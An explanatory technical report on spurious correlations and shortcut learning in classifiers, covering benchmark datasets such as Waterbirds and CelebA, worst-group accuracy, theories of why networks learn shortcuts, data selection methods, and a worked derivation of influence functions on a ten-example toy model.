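# Spurious correlations in trained models and their removal through instance attribution

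## What is a spurious correlation, and how is a model's reliance on one measured?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. A model that relies on this link does well on data resembling its training set but fails where the link doesn't hold. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers in the images, because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. One way to address such failures is instance attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a model's behaviour. Researchers use these scores to find the examples that led the model to rely on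 a spurious correlation and to undo their effect.

Much of this research relies on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, give the counts for the 4,795 training images:

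| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Group sizes differ slightly between copies of the dataset. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486 and 1,069 for the two large groups. Moving twelve birds from one class to the other would account for the difference.

The bird's appearance is the core attribute, the feature that should determine the label. The background is the spurious attribute, and a shortcut is a learned rule that predicts the label from the spurious attribute. An example is aligned if its spurious attribute points to the right label and conflicting if it points to a wrong one, as it does for the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. A group is all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Group labels are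 annotations that record each example's spurious attribute.

Whether an attribute is core or spurious depends on the task rather than anything in the pixels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the distraction. The survey also separates two kinds of correlation that a model can exploit: those that exist in the world (waterbirds do spend their time near water) and those that sampling introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

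Definitions differ. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, though *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such a correlation may still be stable and useful. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) requires the attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that even a perfect correlation in the data can be spurious, because its strength is unrelated to its relevance. This objection seems right, so this report uses relevance to the task as its criterion.

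### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A network turns an image into a probability for each label by way of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The loss is a single number for how badly it does on one example. In classification this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label: 0.01 if that probability was 99%, 0.69 at 50%, 4.6 at 1%. Standard training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights θ with the smallest average loss over all n training examples z₁ to zₙ:

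θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the total weight. The formula has no term that favours the bird over the background.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises when that weight increases slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the slopes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

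The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how its slopes change as the weights change. With a single weight, it is one number. Suppose the loss near its minimum is a bowl, ½hθ², with curvature h. Adding a small term gθ tilts the bowl and moves its bottom from 0 to −g/h, which is roughly what happens when one training example counts slightly more in training. The bottom moves much less when the bowl is narrow (large h) than when it is shallow. With many weights, the shift is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Influence functions use this calculation to estimate how a training example affected a model. A network with 25 million weights has a Hessian with 625 trillion entries, so practical methods use approximations.

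### Worst-group accuracy

A rule that uses only the background, calling every bird over water a waterbird and every bird over land a landbird, is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set, or 95.0%. It is wrong on every image where bird and background conflict, so its accuracy is 0% in two of the four groups. On a test set with the same mix of groups, its average accuracy would also be 95%, which would hide this failure. Delzer and Bender observe that test sets often share the training set's correlations, so average accuracy overstates how well a model will generalise.

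Worst-group accuracy is the usual remedy. One computes the accuracy separately in each group and reports the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups (y, a) of accuracy(y, a)

where y is the label and a the value of the spurious attribute. The background rule scores 0%.

Real networks fall in between. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on Waterbirds with standard training until it fitted the training set perfectly, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. Their test set splits landbirds evenly over the two backgrounds (2,255 images each) and waterbirds likewise (642 each), so they calculated the average by weighting the group accuracies by the training proportions. With this weighting, a fall from 100% to 60% on waterbirds on land lowers the average by about half a point. A plain average over the same test images would penalize reliance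 on the background far more, and the background-only rule would score 50%.

Worst-group accuracy varies a good deal with the training recipe, so a correction that raises it by 30 points has achieved different things depending on where it started. Sagawa and colleagues got 21.3% instead of 60.0% on Waterbirds when they penalised large weights heavily, and 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data. Average accuracy (training mix) was still 95.7% and 93.8%, respectively. Lu and Ji report 11.8% for their own standard training.

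Worst-group accuracy is also noisy when groups are small. The test set of the face dataset CelebA has 180 blond men, and Sagawa and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.7 points for their baseline's worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are chosen. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) notes that any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if its mistakes are put in a group of their own. The measure is meaningful only for groups that someone had reason to care about beforehand. Worst-group accuracy can also improve at the expense of other measures. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a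 label that are correct.

Lu and Ji add the conflict shortcut rate, which is the share of conflicting examples on which the model gives the answer that the spurious attribute suggests. With two labels, this equals the error rate over all conflicting examples. With more labels, the error rate can be higher, because a model can be wrong without following the shortcut.

### Counterfactual bias

Accuracy by group shows where a model errs. It does not show directly that the background was the reason. For that one can change the background, leave the bird alone, and see whether the prediction moves. Two examples that differ only in the spurious attribute form a counterfactual pair, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning*, define the counterfactual bias of a model as the average change in predicted probability over a set of such pairs:

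B = average over i of | P(ŷ | xᵢ, aᵢ) − P(ŷ | xᵢ, āᵢ) |

Here xᵢ is everything about example i except the spurious attribute, aᵢ is the attribute's actual value, and āᵢ is its altered value. If the model assigns a waterbird probability of 0.9 to a gull over the sea and 0.3 to the same gull in a forest, that pair contributes 0.6. The measure ranges from 0 to 1.

Counterfactual bias can disagree with worst-group accuracy in both directions. If changing the background lowers the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.70, the bias is 0.25, but the answer stays the same and so does the accuracy. A model that gave every image the same output would have a counterfactual bias of zero and be useless. The two measures are therefore best reported together.

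Making the pairs is the hardest step. One can recolour a digit or flip the gender entry in a row of a census table, but one can't change the gender of a face in a photograph by changing a single value. For CelebA, Chen and colleagues instead matched each picture with one of a different person of the other gender who had the same hair label and as many other annotated traits in common as possible. They concede that these pairs are "not that strict". A bias measured on them includes the effect of whatever else differs between the two people, so it is less reliable than a bias measured on coloured digits. Their standard model on CelebA had a bias of 0.42, with accuracy of 94.9% on the whole test set, 66.3% on a balanced one and 47.4% in the worst group.

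### The other test sets

**CelebA** is a collection of celebrity photographs with annotated traits. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. Jain and colleagues also use a version they call CelebA-Age, where the label is old or young and the training set overrepresents old men and young women.

**MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the second sentence, because crowd workers tended to write contradictions by negating the first sentence.

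**Colored MNIST** pairs each of the ten handwritten digits with its own colour. Chen and colleagues use versions in which 95%, 99% or 99.5% of the training images have the colour paired with their digit.

The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024) for CelebA and from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Test |
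|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond, man | 1,387 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 34,597 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 6,655 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 40,496 |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 886 |
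| MultiNLI | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 39,930 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1,148 |

CelebA is less clear-cut than Waterbirds. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) calculates that 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond, against 2.0% of the men. Because most women are not blond, a rule that called all women blond and all men not blond would be right only 55% of the time, compared with 85% for never answering "blond". Gender can influence a prediction here, but it can't substitute for hair color. Papers that call blond women the aligned group and non-blond women a conflicting one mean aligned relative to the overall rate of blondness. Some experiments use less data; Lu and Ji, for example, train on about a tenth of CelebA, which leaves them 138 blond men.

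With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On MultiNLI, they measured 82.5% and 65.7%. The averages are again for the mix of groups in the training data.

### Label noise, under-representation and confounding

An image of a waterbird in a bamboo forest conflicts with the background shortcut, but its label is correct. Such examples are easy to confuse with label noise, where the label itself is wrong, because a model that has learned the majority pattern will tend to have a high loss on both. Deleting a mislabelled example generally helps, while deleting a conflicting one removes some of the little evidence in the training set against the shortcut.

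Under-representation is harder to keep apart. Yang and colleagues treat an input x as a core part and an attribute a, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(core | y) / P(core)] × [P(a | y, core) / P(a | core)] × P(y)

A spurious correlation appears in the middle factor, which exceeds 1 when the attribute is more common with this label than in general. If only a tenth of landbirds and a tenth of waterbirds had water behind them, a model might do badly on water scenes for lack of examples. But the background would carry no information about the label, so the model would have no shortcut to learn. The last factor accounts for rare labels.

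Real datasets combine these problems. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Because 77% of its training birds are landbirds, low accuracy on waterbirds on land could come partly from the rarity of waterbirds as well as from the background. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, and only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word. But according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, 76.1% of the pairs with negation are contradictions, against 30.0% of those without, so MultiNLI seems to have a spurious correlation too.

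Papers in this field often call such a model or dataset "confounded". In causal inference, a confounder is a third variable that affects both a treatment and an outcome and so produces a non-causal association between them (*Causal Machine Learning*, 2022). Machine-learning papers tend to use the word for the misleading attribute itself. Delzer and Bender, for instance, give each image a "confounder label" that records whether a watermark is present. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* applies the causal sense to birds in the wild. In its causal diagram, a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird, so the confounder is the core attribute and the background is one of its effects. In the Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, the link exists because the researchers chose each background based on the label. "Deconfounding"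 a model therefore has a narrower meaning than it does in epidemiology. It means making the model's predictions independent of the spurious attribute, conditional on the core attribute.

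## Why do models learn a shortcut when a better feature is available?

A spurious attribute can improve a model's predictions when the core attribute is noisy. If a bird is half hidden, for example, the background adds information about the label, so the best predictor for the training distribution uses both. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for linear regression, where relying on the spurious feature can lower the loss on test data that resemble the training data. Waterbirds and CelebA are more puzzling, because the bird's body or the hair colour is enough to determine the label. A network could reach zero training loss on Waterbirds without using the background, but standard training still produces models that depend on it.

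### A model with ten examples and two weights

A very small model shows how this can happen. Take ten training examples with labels +1 or −1, each with a core input of size 1 and a spurious input of size 2. Multiplying every input by its label puts both classes in the same form: the nine aligned examples become (1, 2) and the one conflicting example becomes (1, −2). The model has one weight per input, w = (w_core, w_spur), and no constant term. Its margin on an example is w_core × core + w_spur × spurious, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Training minimises

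mean of ½(1 − margin)² + ½(w_core² + w_spur²)

The first term pulls every margin towards 1 and the second penalises large weights. At the minimum both slopes are zero, which gives two equations:

2 w_core + 1.6 w_spur = 1
1.6 w_core + 5 w_spur = 1.6

The solution is w = (0.328, 0.215). Aligned examples get a margin of 0.328 + 0.430 = 0.758. The conflicting example gets 0.328 − 0.430 = −0.102, so the model misclassifies it, although the core input alone would classify all ten examples correctly. The table shows the results for three penalty strengths, where strength 1 corresponds to the formula above.

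| Penalty strength | Core weight | Spurious weight | Margin, aligned | Margin, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.790 | 0.082 | 0.954 | 0.626 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.215 | 0.758 | −0.102 |

Without the weight penalty, the model does not rely on the shortcut. A margin of 1 on an aligned example requires a core weight of 1, for a penalty of 0.5, or a spurious weight of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.125. Because of this difference, a model restricted to the spurious input reaches a total loss of 0.244 despite getting one example in ten wrong, slightly better than the 0.250 of a model restricted to the core input. A preference for small weights therefore favours whichever feature gives the same margin with a smaller weight, and the conflicting example is too rare to outweigh the reduction in penalty.

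Stopping early has a similar effect. When the weights start at zero, the first gradient step is proportional to the average input, (1, 1.6), so the spurious weight grows faster. With no penalty and a step size of 0.1, the model misclassifies the conflicting example for the first 14 steps, then classifies it correctly. Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 results on Waterbirds show the same pattern. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply with a heavy weight penalty, and even more when training stopped after a single pass.

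The toy model assumes that the spurious input is larger, without defining "larger" for something like a lake in a photograph. It also predicts that long training without a penalty removes the shortcut, but shortcuts persist in real networks.

### Simplicity bias

One proposal is that networks learn the feature with the simplest rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. Fewer pieces means a simpler feature. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along an axis (a "5-slab").

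Their main synthetic dataset had 50 inputs, one simple and 49 of the 5-slab kind, each enough on its own to predict the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled some of the inputs across examples to see which ones a network used. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple input but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones. This held for several architectures, and even with 249 complex inputs and one simple one. The networks could learn the complex inputs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple input was removed.

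The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and a one above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other cue.

In another dataset, the networks still relied on the simple input, even though it could predict the label only 95% of the time and every complex input was perfect. They scored about 95% on test data. Their accuracy on the training data was 98% to 99.9%, more than the simple input alone allows, so they must have fitted many of the exceptions in some way that did not carry over to new examples.

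This explanation is less certain for Waterbirds. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features in real data are the simple ones, but we can't tell whether a lake is simpler than a gull by counting the pieces of a decision boundary. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

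Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give more direct evidence that networks learn the background earlier. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, they split Waterbirds images into bird and background and recorded a network's output on each part during training. For landbirds on land, the output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. But in the worst group, networks with standard training are more accurate than a rule that uses only the background, so networks trained on Waterbirds seem to rely on the background partly rather than entirely.

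### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias explains which feature a model learns first, but not why the other fails to catch up. One reason is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the right label, shrinks as an example's margin grows. With two labels, a margin of m scales the example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. Once the background has given most aligned images a large margin, they contribute very little to learning what a bird looks like, even though they all contain one.

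*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it in cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined it more broadly: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The ten-example model meets this definition because its core weight falls from 0.5 when the spurious input has size 0 to 0.405 at size 1 and 0.328 at size 2. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, in networks wide enough to behave like linear models, starvation occurs for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

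They also showed this in a small experiment with two curved classes of points. The classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the classes just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, weight penalties, dropout (randomly disabling units during training) and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

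Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the square of the network's outputs instead of the square of its weights. This limits the margin that any one feature can build up. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average test accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version they used for CelebA had four settings to tune.

They also report a large gain on a two-class Colored MNIST, from 23.7% to 68.4%, on test data where the link between colour and label is reversed. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts that compete with a better feature, because colour is the better predictor in the training data. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the training label 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the portion of the data. The experiment does show that the remedy leaves the shortcut in place. Given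 only the colour, the corrected model followed it as often as the standard one, but with less confidence, so the shape could override it when both were present.

### The margin preference of cross-entropy

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after a model fits all its training data. In a linear model, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest norm of any weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Training therefore favors weights that are small relative to the margin they achieve, even when the loss has no penalty on weight size.

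In the two-weight model this preference is harmless. The conditions w_core + 2w_spur ≥ 1 and w_core − 2w_spur ≥ 1 can hold together only if w_core is at least 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0). Real images have thousands of other details, however, and some of them are peculiar to a single picture. Suppose the conflicting example has a third input of size 4 that is zero for all the others. The smallest solution is now (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Its squared length is ⅓, against 1 for the core-only solution. Every training example has a margin of exactly 1:

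- aligned: ⅓ + ⅔ = 1
- conflicting: ⅓ − ⅔ + 4⁄3 = 1

A new conflicting example won't share that peculiar detail, so its margin is ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓ and the model gets it wrong. The model still relies on the shortcut, even with perfect training accuracy and no explicit penalty.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied this effect using 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. A linear model trained with cross-entropy reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It correctly classified about 90% of new examples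 where the shortcut agreed with the label, but only about 30% of those where it disagreed.

They proved that this happens whenever conflicting examples are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. The proof builds the noise weights by multiplying each conflicting example's noise by its label and adding up the results. With d noise inputs, these weights raise the margin of each conflicting example in proportion to d. They change the margins of the aligned examples only in proportion to the square root of d, because the noise in those examples is unrelated and mostly cancels. Given enough noise inputs, the model can therefore fit the conflicting examples through noise with little effect on the aligned ones.

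If unequal margins are the cause, making them equal should help. Puli and colleagues proved that when a linear model of this kind has fewer weights than training examples, it can have the same margin on every example only by using the core input alone. They tried four losses that discourage margins from growing too large. These raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA. The figures are averages over only two runs, with settings chosen on validation data that had group labels. When the researchers chose settings without group labels, all four losses still beat standard training on both datasets.

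### Memorising the exceptions

In both the extended toy model and the experiment of Puli and colleagues, the model follows the shortcut and fits the exceptions one at a time. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines how this depends on model size. An over-parameterised model is large enough to fit its training set perfectly, and it can do so in many ways. The paper compares two of them.

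A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the conflicting examples, and the squared size of its weights is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the number of those examples. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise every example where noise makes that feature predict the wrong label. These examples are a fixed share of the training set, so the squared size of its weights grows with the total number of examples. If conflicting examples are rare and the core feature is much noisier than the spurious one, the shortcut requires less memorising and a preference for small weights selects it. The theorem needs extreme conditions, with at most about one conflicting example in 2,000, whereas Waterbirds has one in 20.

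For their experiments they trained models of increasing size with a reweighted loss that gives each group equal total weight:

| Dataset | Small model, worst-group accuracy | Models that fit the training set perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy improved with model size in both cases. In simulations, larger models stopped doing worse on the smallest groups once the researchers removed the spurious feature or made the groups equal in size. These results apply to reweighted training, a condition that the common summary "bigger models rely more on shortcuts" leaves out. With standard training, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

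Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for signs of memorisation in a fully trained Waterbirds network by blurring its training images. The blur changed the predicted label for about 70% of the conflicting images (those where the bird and background don't match), against 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar takes this as a sign that the network had memorised the conflicting images, but the result fits equally well with a network that had learned to recognise birds and also used the background. Blur removes fine detail such as the shape of a beak and leaves the broad colours of a background, so such a network would also change its answer on these images. The network correctly classified 57.3% of new waterbirds on land, which memorisation alone can't explain. The experiment covers one dataset and one training run.

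### Core features inside biased networks

In a deep network, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach a decision. A network may therefore rely on a shortcut because it hasn't learned the core feature, or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second explanation is often correct. Networks trained in the standard way had learned the core features, and retraining only the last layer on data without the spurious correlation was enough to make them use those features.

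*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reached a similar result with a different method, removing connections from fully trained networks without extensive retraining. The resulting smaller networks relied much more on the core attribute. On CelebA, the original network grouped pictures of people without blond hair by gender, while the pruned network mixed men and women.

These results are evidence against the strong claim that simplicity bias or gradient starvation prevents a network from ever learning the core feature. They don't contradict the definition of gradient starvation that Pezeshki and colleagues use, which requires only a weaker response to that feature. However, Waterbirds networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they may have learned some bird features there rather than from the biased data.

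### Where the explanations agree and differ

All of these explanations agree that early in training the model learns to predict the label of most examples from the spurious attribute, and that the aligned examples then do little to improve the core feature. They differ on why the model comes to rely on one feature over another and on what would change that.

When both features are linear, as in the experiment of Puli and colleagues, they have the same number of boundary pieces, so simplicity measured that way can't explain why the model learns the shortcut. A preference for large margins can, because the shortcut is larger. But Shah and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer network can learn a simple feature over a complex one that separates the classes by a wider margin, the opposite of what one would expect if networks preferred large margins in the input. In the partial reconciliation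 that *Gradient Starvation* offers, a network may maximise the margin in its internal features and still have a small margin in the original input.

The explanations also differ on model size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' memorisation argument concerns models with far more weights than examples. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, a model with 300 weights learned the shortcut from 1,000 examples, so over-parameterisation isn't necessary for the problem, though it can make it worse.

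Reweighting, which counts conflicting examples more heavily, doesn't change the max-margin solution for a linear model that can fit all its data, because that solution depends on which examples are present, not their weights. Discarding aligned examples does change it, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer of them to memorise. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues observed the same difference in large networks, where making the model larger lowered accuracy on the worst group under reweighting but raised it after they discarded aligned examples.

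The effect of weight penalties is unsettled. A stronger penalty increases reliance on the shortcut in the ten-example model, and Sagawa and colleagues found the same on Waterbirds in 2019. But when Puli and colleagues trained on CelebA, their best standard run combined a higher learning rate with a stronger penalty, and beat another combination by 20 points in the worst group. They suggest that these settings made training too unstable for margins to grow. That may be right, but they changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

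Both the starvation and margin accounts predict that spectral decoupling works, so its success alone does not favour either. However, Puli and colleagues point out that it also works in their linear experiment, where an assumption behind the starvation theory fails. This favours the margin account, at least for linear models.

### Which examples create the shortcut?

Aligned examples contribute most to the shortcut when the background is obvious and the bird is hard to recognise. If the nine aligned examples in the toy model had a core input of 2 instead of 1, as clearly visible birds would, the fitted weights would be (0.340, 0.089). The model would then classify the conflicting example correctly, with a margin of 0.162.

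According to Fazla and Hashemi, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) showed in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that even a small number of examples with simple spurious features and complex core features can make a trained network rely mainly on the spurious features.

Such examples are hard to find without group labels because the usual measures of difficulty mix the two attributes. Fazla and Hashemi proved, for a simplified model of wide networks, that early in training the loss depends on whether an example is aligned and hardly at all on how clear its core feature is. This holds when the spurious feature's strength, multiplied by 2α − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where α is the share of aligned examples. If strength is the square of an input's size, the ten-example model meets this condition, since 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 is greater than the core feature's strength of 1.

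*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five difficulty scores identify examples that conflict with the shortcut. On Waterbirds, ranking images by how often the network learned and then forgot them gave an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. Scores based on an image's distance from typical images did little better than chance on three more realistic datasets.

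Fazla and Hashemi trained two networks to separate the two kinds of difficulty. The first gave extra weight to examples it already fitted well, which pushed it towards the shortcut. The second learned what the first had not. Each example's average loss in the first network measured how poorly the shortcut fitted it, and its average loss in the second measured how hard its core feature was to learn. They kept the examples that the shortcut fitted poorly, filled the rest of the new training set with other examples chosen by core difficulty, and trained a new network on that set in the standard way.

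The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 10% of the data. MetaShift and UrbanCars are two more image datasets with misleading backgrounds. "Hardest" and "easiest" refer to an ordinary score based on prediction error.

| Training subset | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest examples | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
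| Hardest examples | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random, equal groups (uses group labels) | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, models trained on the easiest examples learn a strong shortcut and models trained on the hardest learn a weak one, as the theory predicts. On MetaShift and UrbanCars, models trained on the hardest examples do worse than models trained on a random subset, so a high loss in these datasets must often reflect something other than a conflict with the background. Dharmasiri and colleagues likewise found that training on a less biased subset doesn't reliably give a more robust model.

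Fazla and Hashemi's selection method does well on all four datasets, but equalizing the groups alone does about as well on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, enough to include all 240 conflicting ones, so most of the gain there probably comes from balance. MetaShift and Colored MNIST provide clearer evidence that it matters which aligned examples remain, since their method beats equal groups by 9 points on the first and 12 on the second. The Colored MNIST margin is uncertain because the equal-groups result varied by nearly 14 points between runs.

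## How is a model's behaviour traced to individual training examples?

The most direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every training image in Waterbirds would take 4,795 further training runs. The measurements would also be imprecise, because networks trained on identical data still differ if they start from different random weights, and this noise easily hides the effect of one image among thousands. Attribution methods therefore either estimate the effect from gradients or train many models on random subsets of the data and use statistics to separate the contributions.

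### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique that statisticians had used since the 1970s. Instead of deleting an example z, they give it slightly more weight in the training objective and calculate how far the minimum moves. Write R(θ) for the objective, including any weight penalty, and ε for the extra weight:

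θ̂(ε) = argmin over θ of R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

Since z already has weight 1/n, setting ε = −1/n removes it. At the new minimum the total gradient has to be zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Now write the new weights as θ̂ + Δ. For a small shift, the gradient of R changes by the Hessian times the shift, so it goes from zero at θ̂ to HΔ. The gradient of ℓ(z) changes as well, but ε multiplies that change, and the product of two small quantities is small enough to ignore. This leaves HΔ + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0, or

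Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

which is the tilted bowl from earlier with many weights instead of one. The derivation assumes that the objective is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum and H has an inverse.

The last step is the chain rule. It converts the shift in the weights into a change in the loss on a probe example, meaning the example whose prediction one wants to explain:

dℓ(probe)/dε = −∇ℓ(probe, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

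Koh and Liang use this derivative as their score, so a positive value means that the training example raises the probe's loss. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, reverse the sign, which makes positive scores the helpful ones. The scores below all have this sign:

I(z, probe) = ∇ℓ(probe, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

Removing z then changes the probe's loss by about I/n. Dividing by n does not change the ranking of training examples, but it is needed to estimate the effect of removing one.

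Conventions for influence scores vary between papers. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures the loss against the model's predicted label, so a positive score means that a training example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. It then standardises the scores over the training set by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. After the mean is subtracted, zero no longer separates helpful examples from harmful ones.

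### Influence in the ten-example model

The model from the previous section is small enough to do all of this by hand. With penalty strength 1 its weights are (0.328, 0.215). Let the probe be a new conflicting example with inputs (1, −2), which the model misclassifies. For squared loss, an example's gradient is −(1 − margin) times its input:

- aligned: −0.242 × (1, 2) = (−0.242, −0.484)
- conflicting, both the training example and the probe: −1.102 × (1, −2) = (−1.102, 2.204)

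The Hessian has rows (2, 1.6) and (1.6, 5), the coefficients in the two equations that determined the weights. Its inverse times the probe's gradient is (−1.215, 0.830), and the product of this vector with each training gradient gives the scores:

- aligned: (−1.215)(−0.242) + (0.830)(−0.484) = −0.108
- conflicting: (−1.215)(−1.102) + (0.830)(2.204) = 3.17

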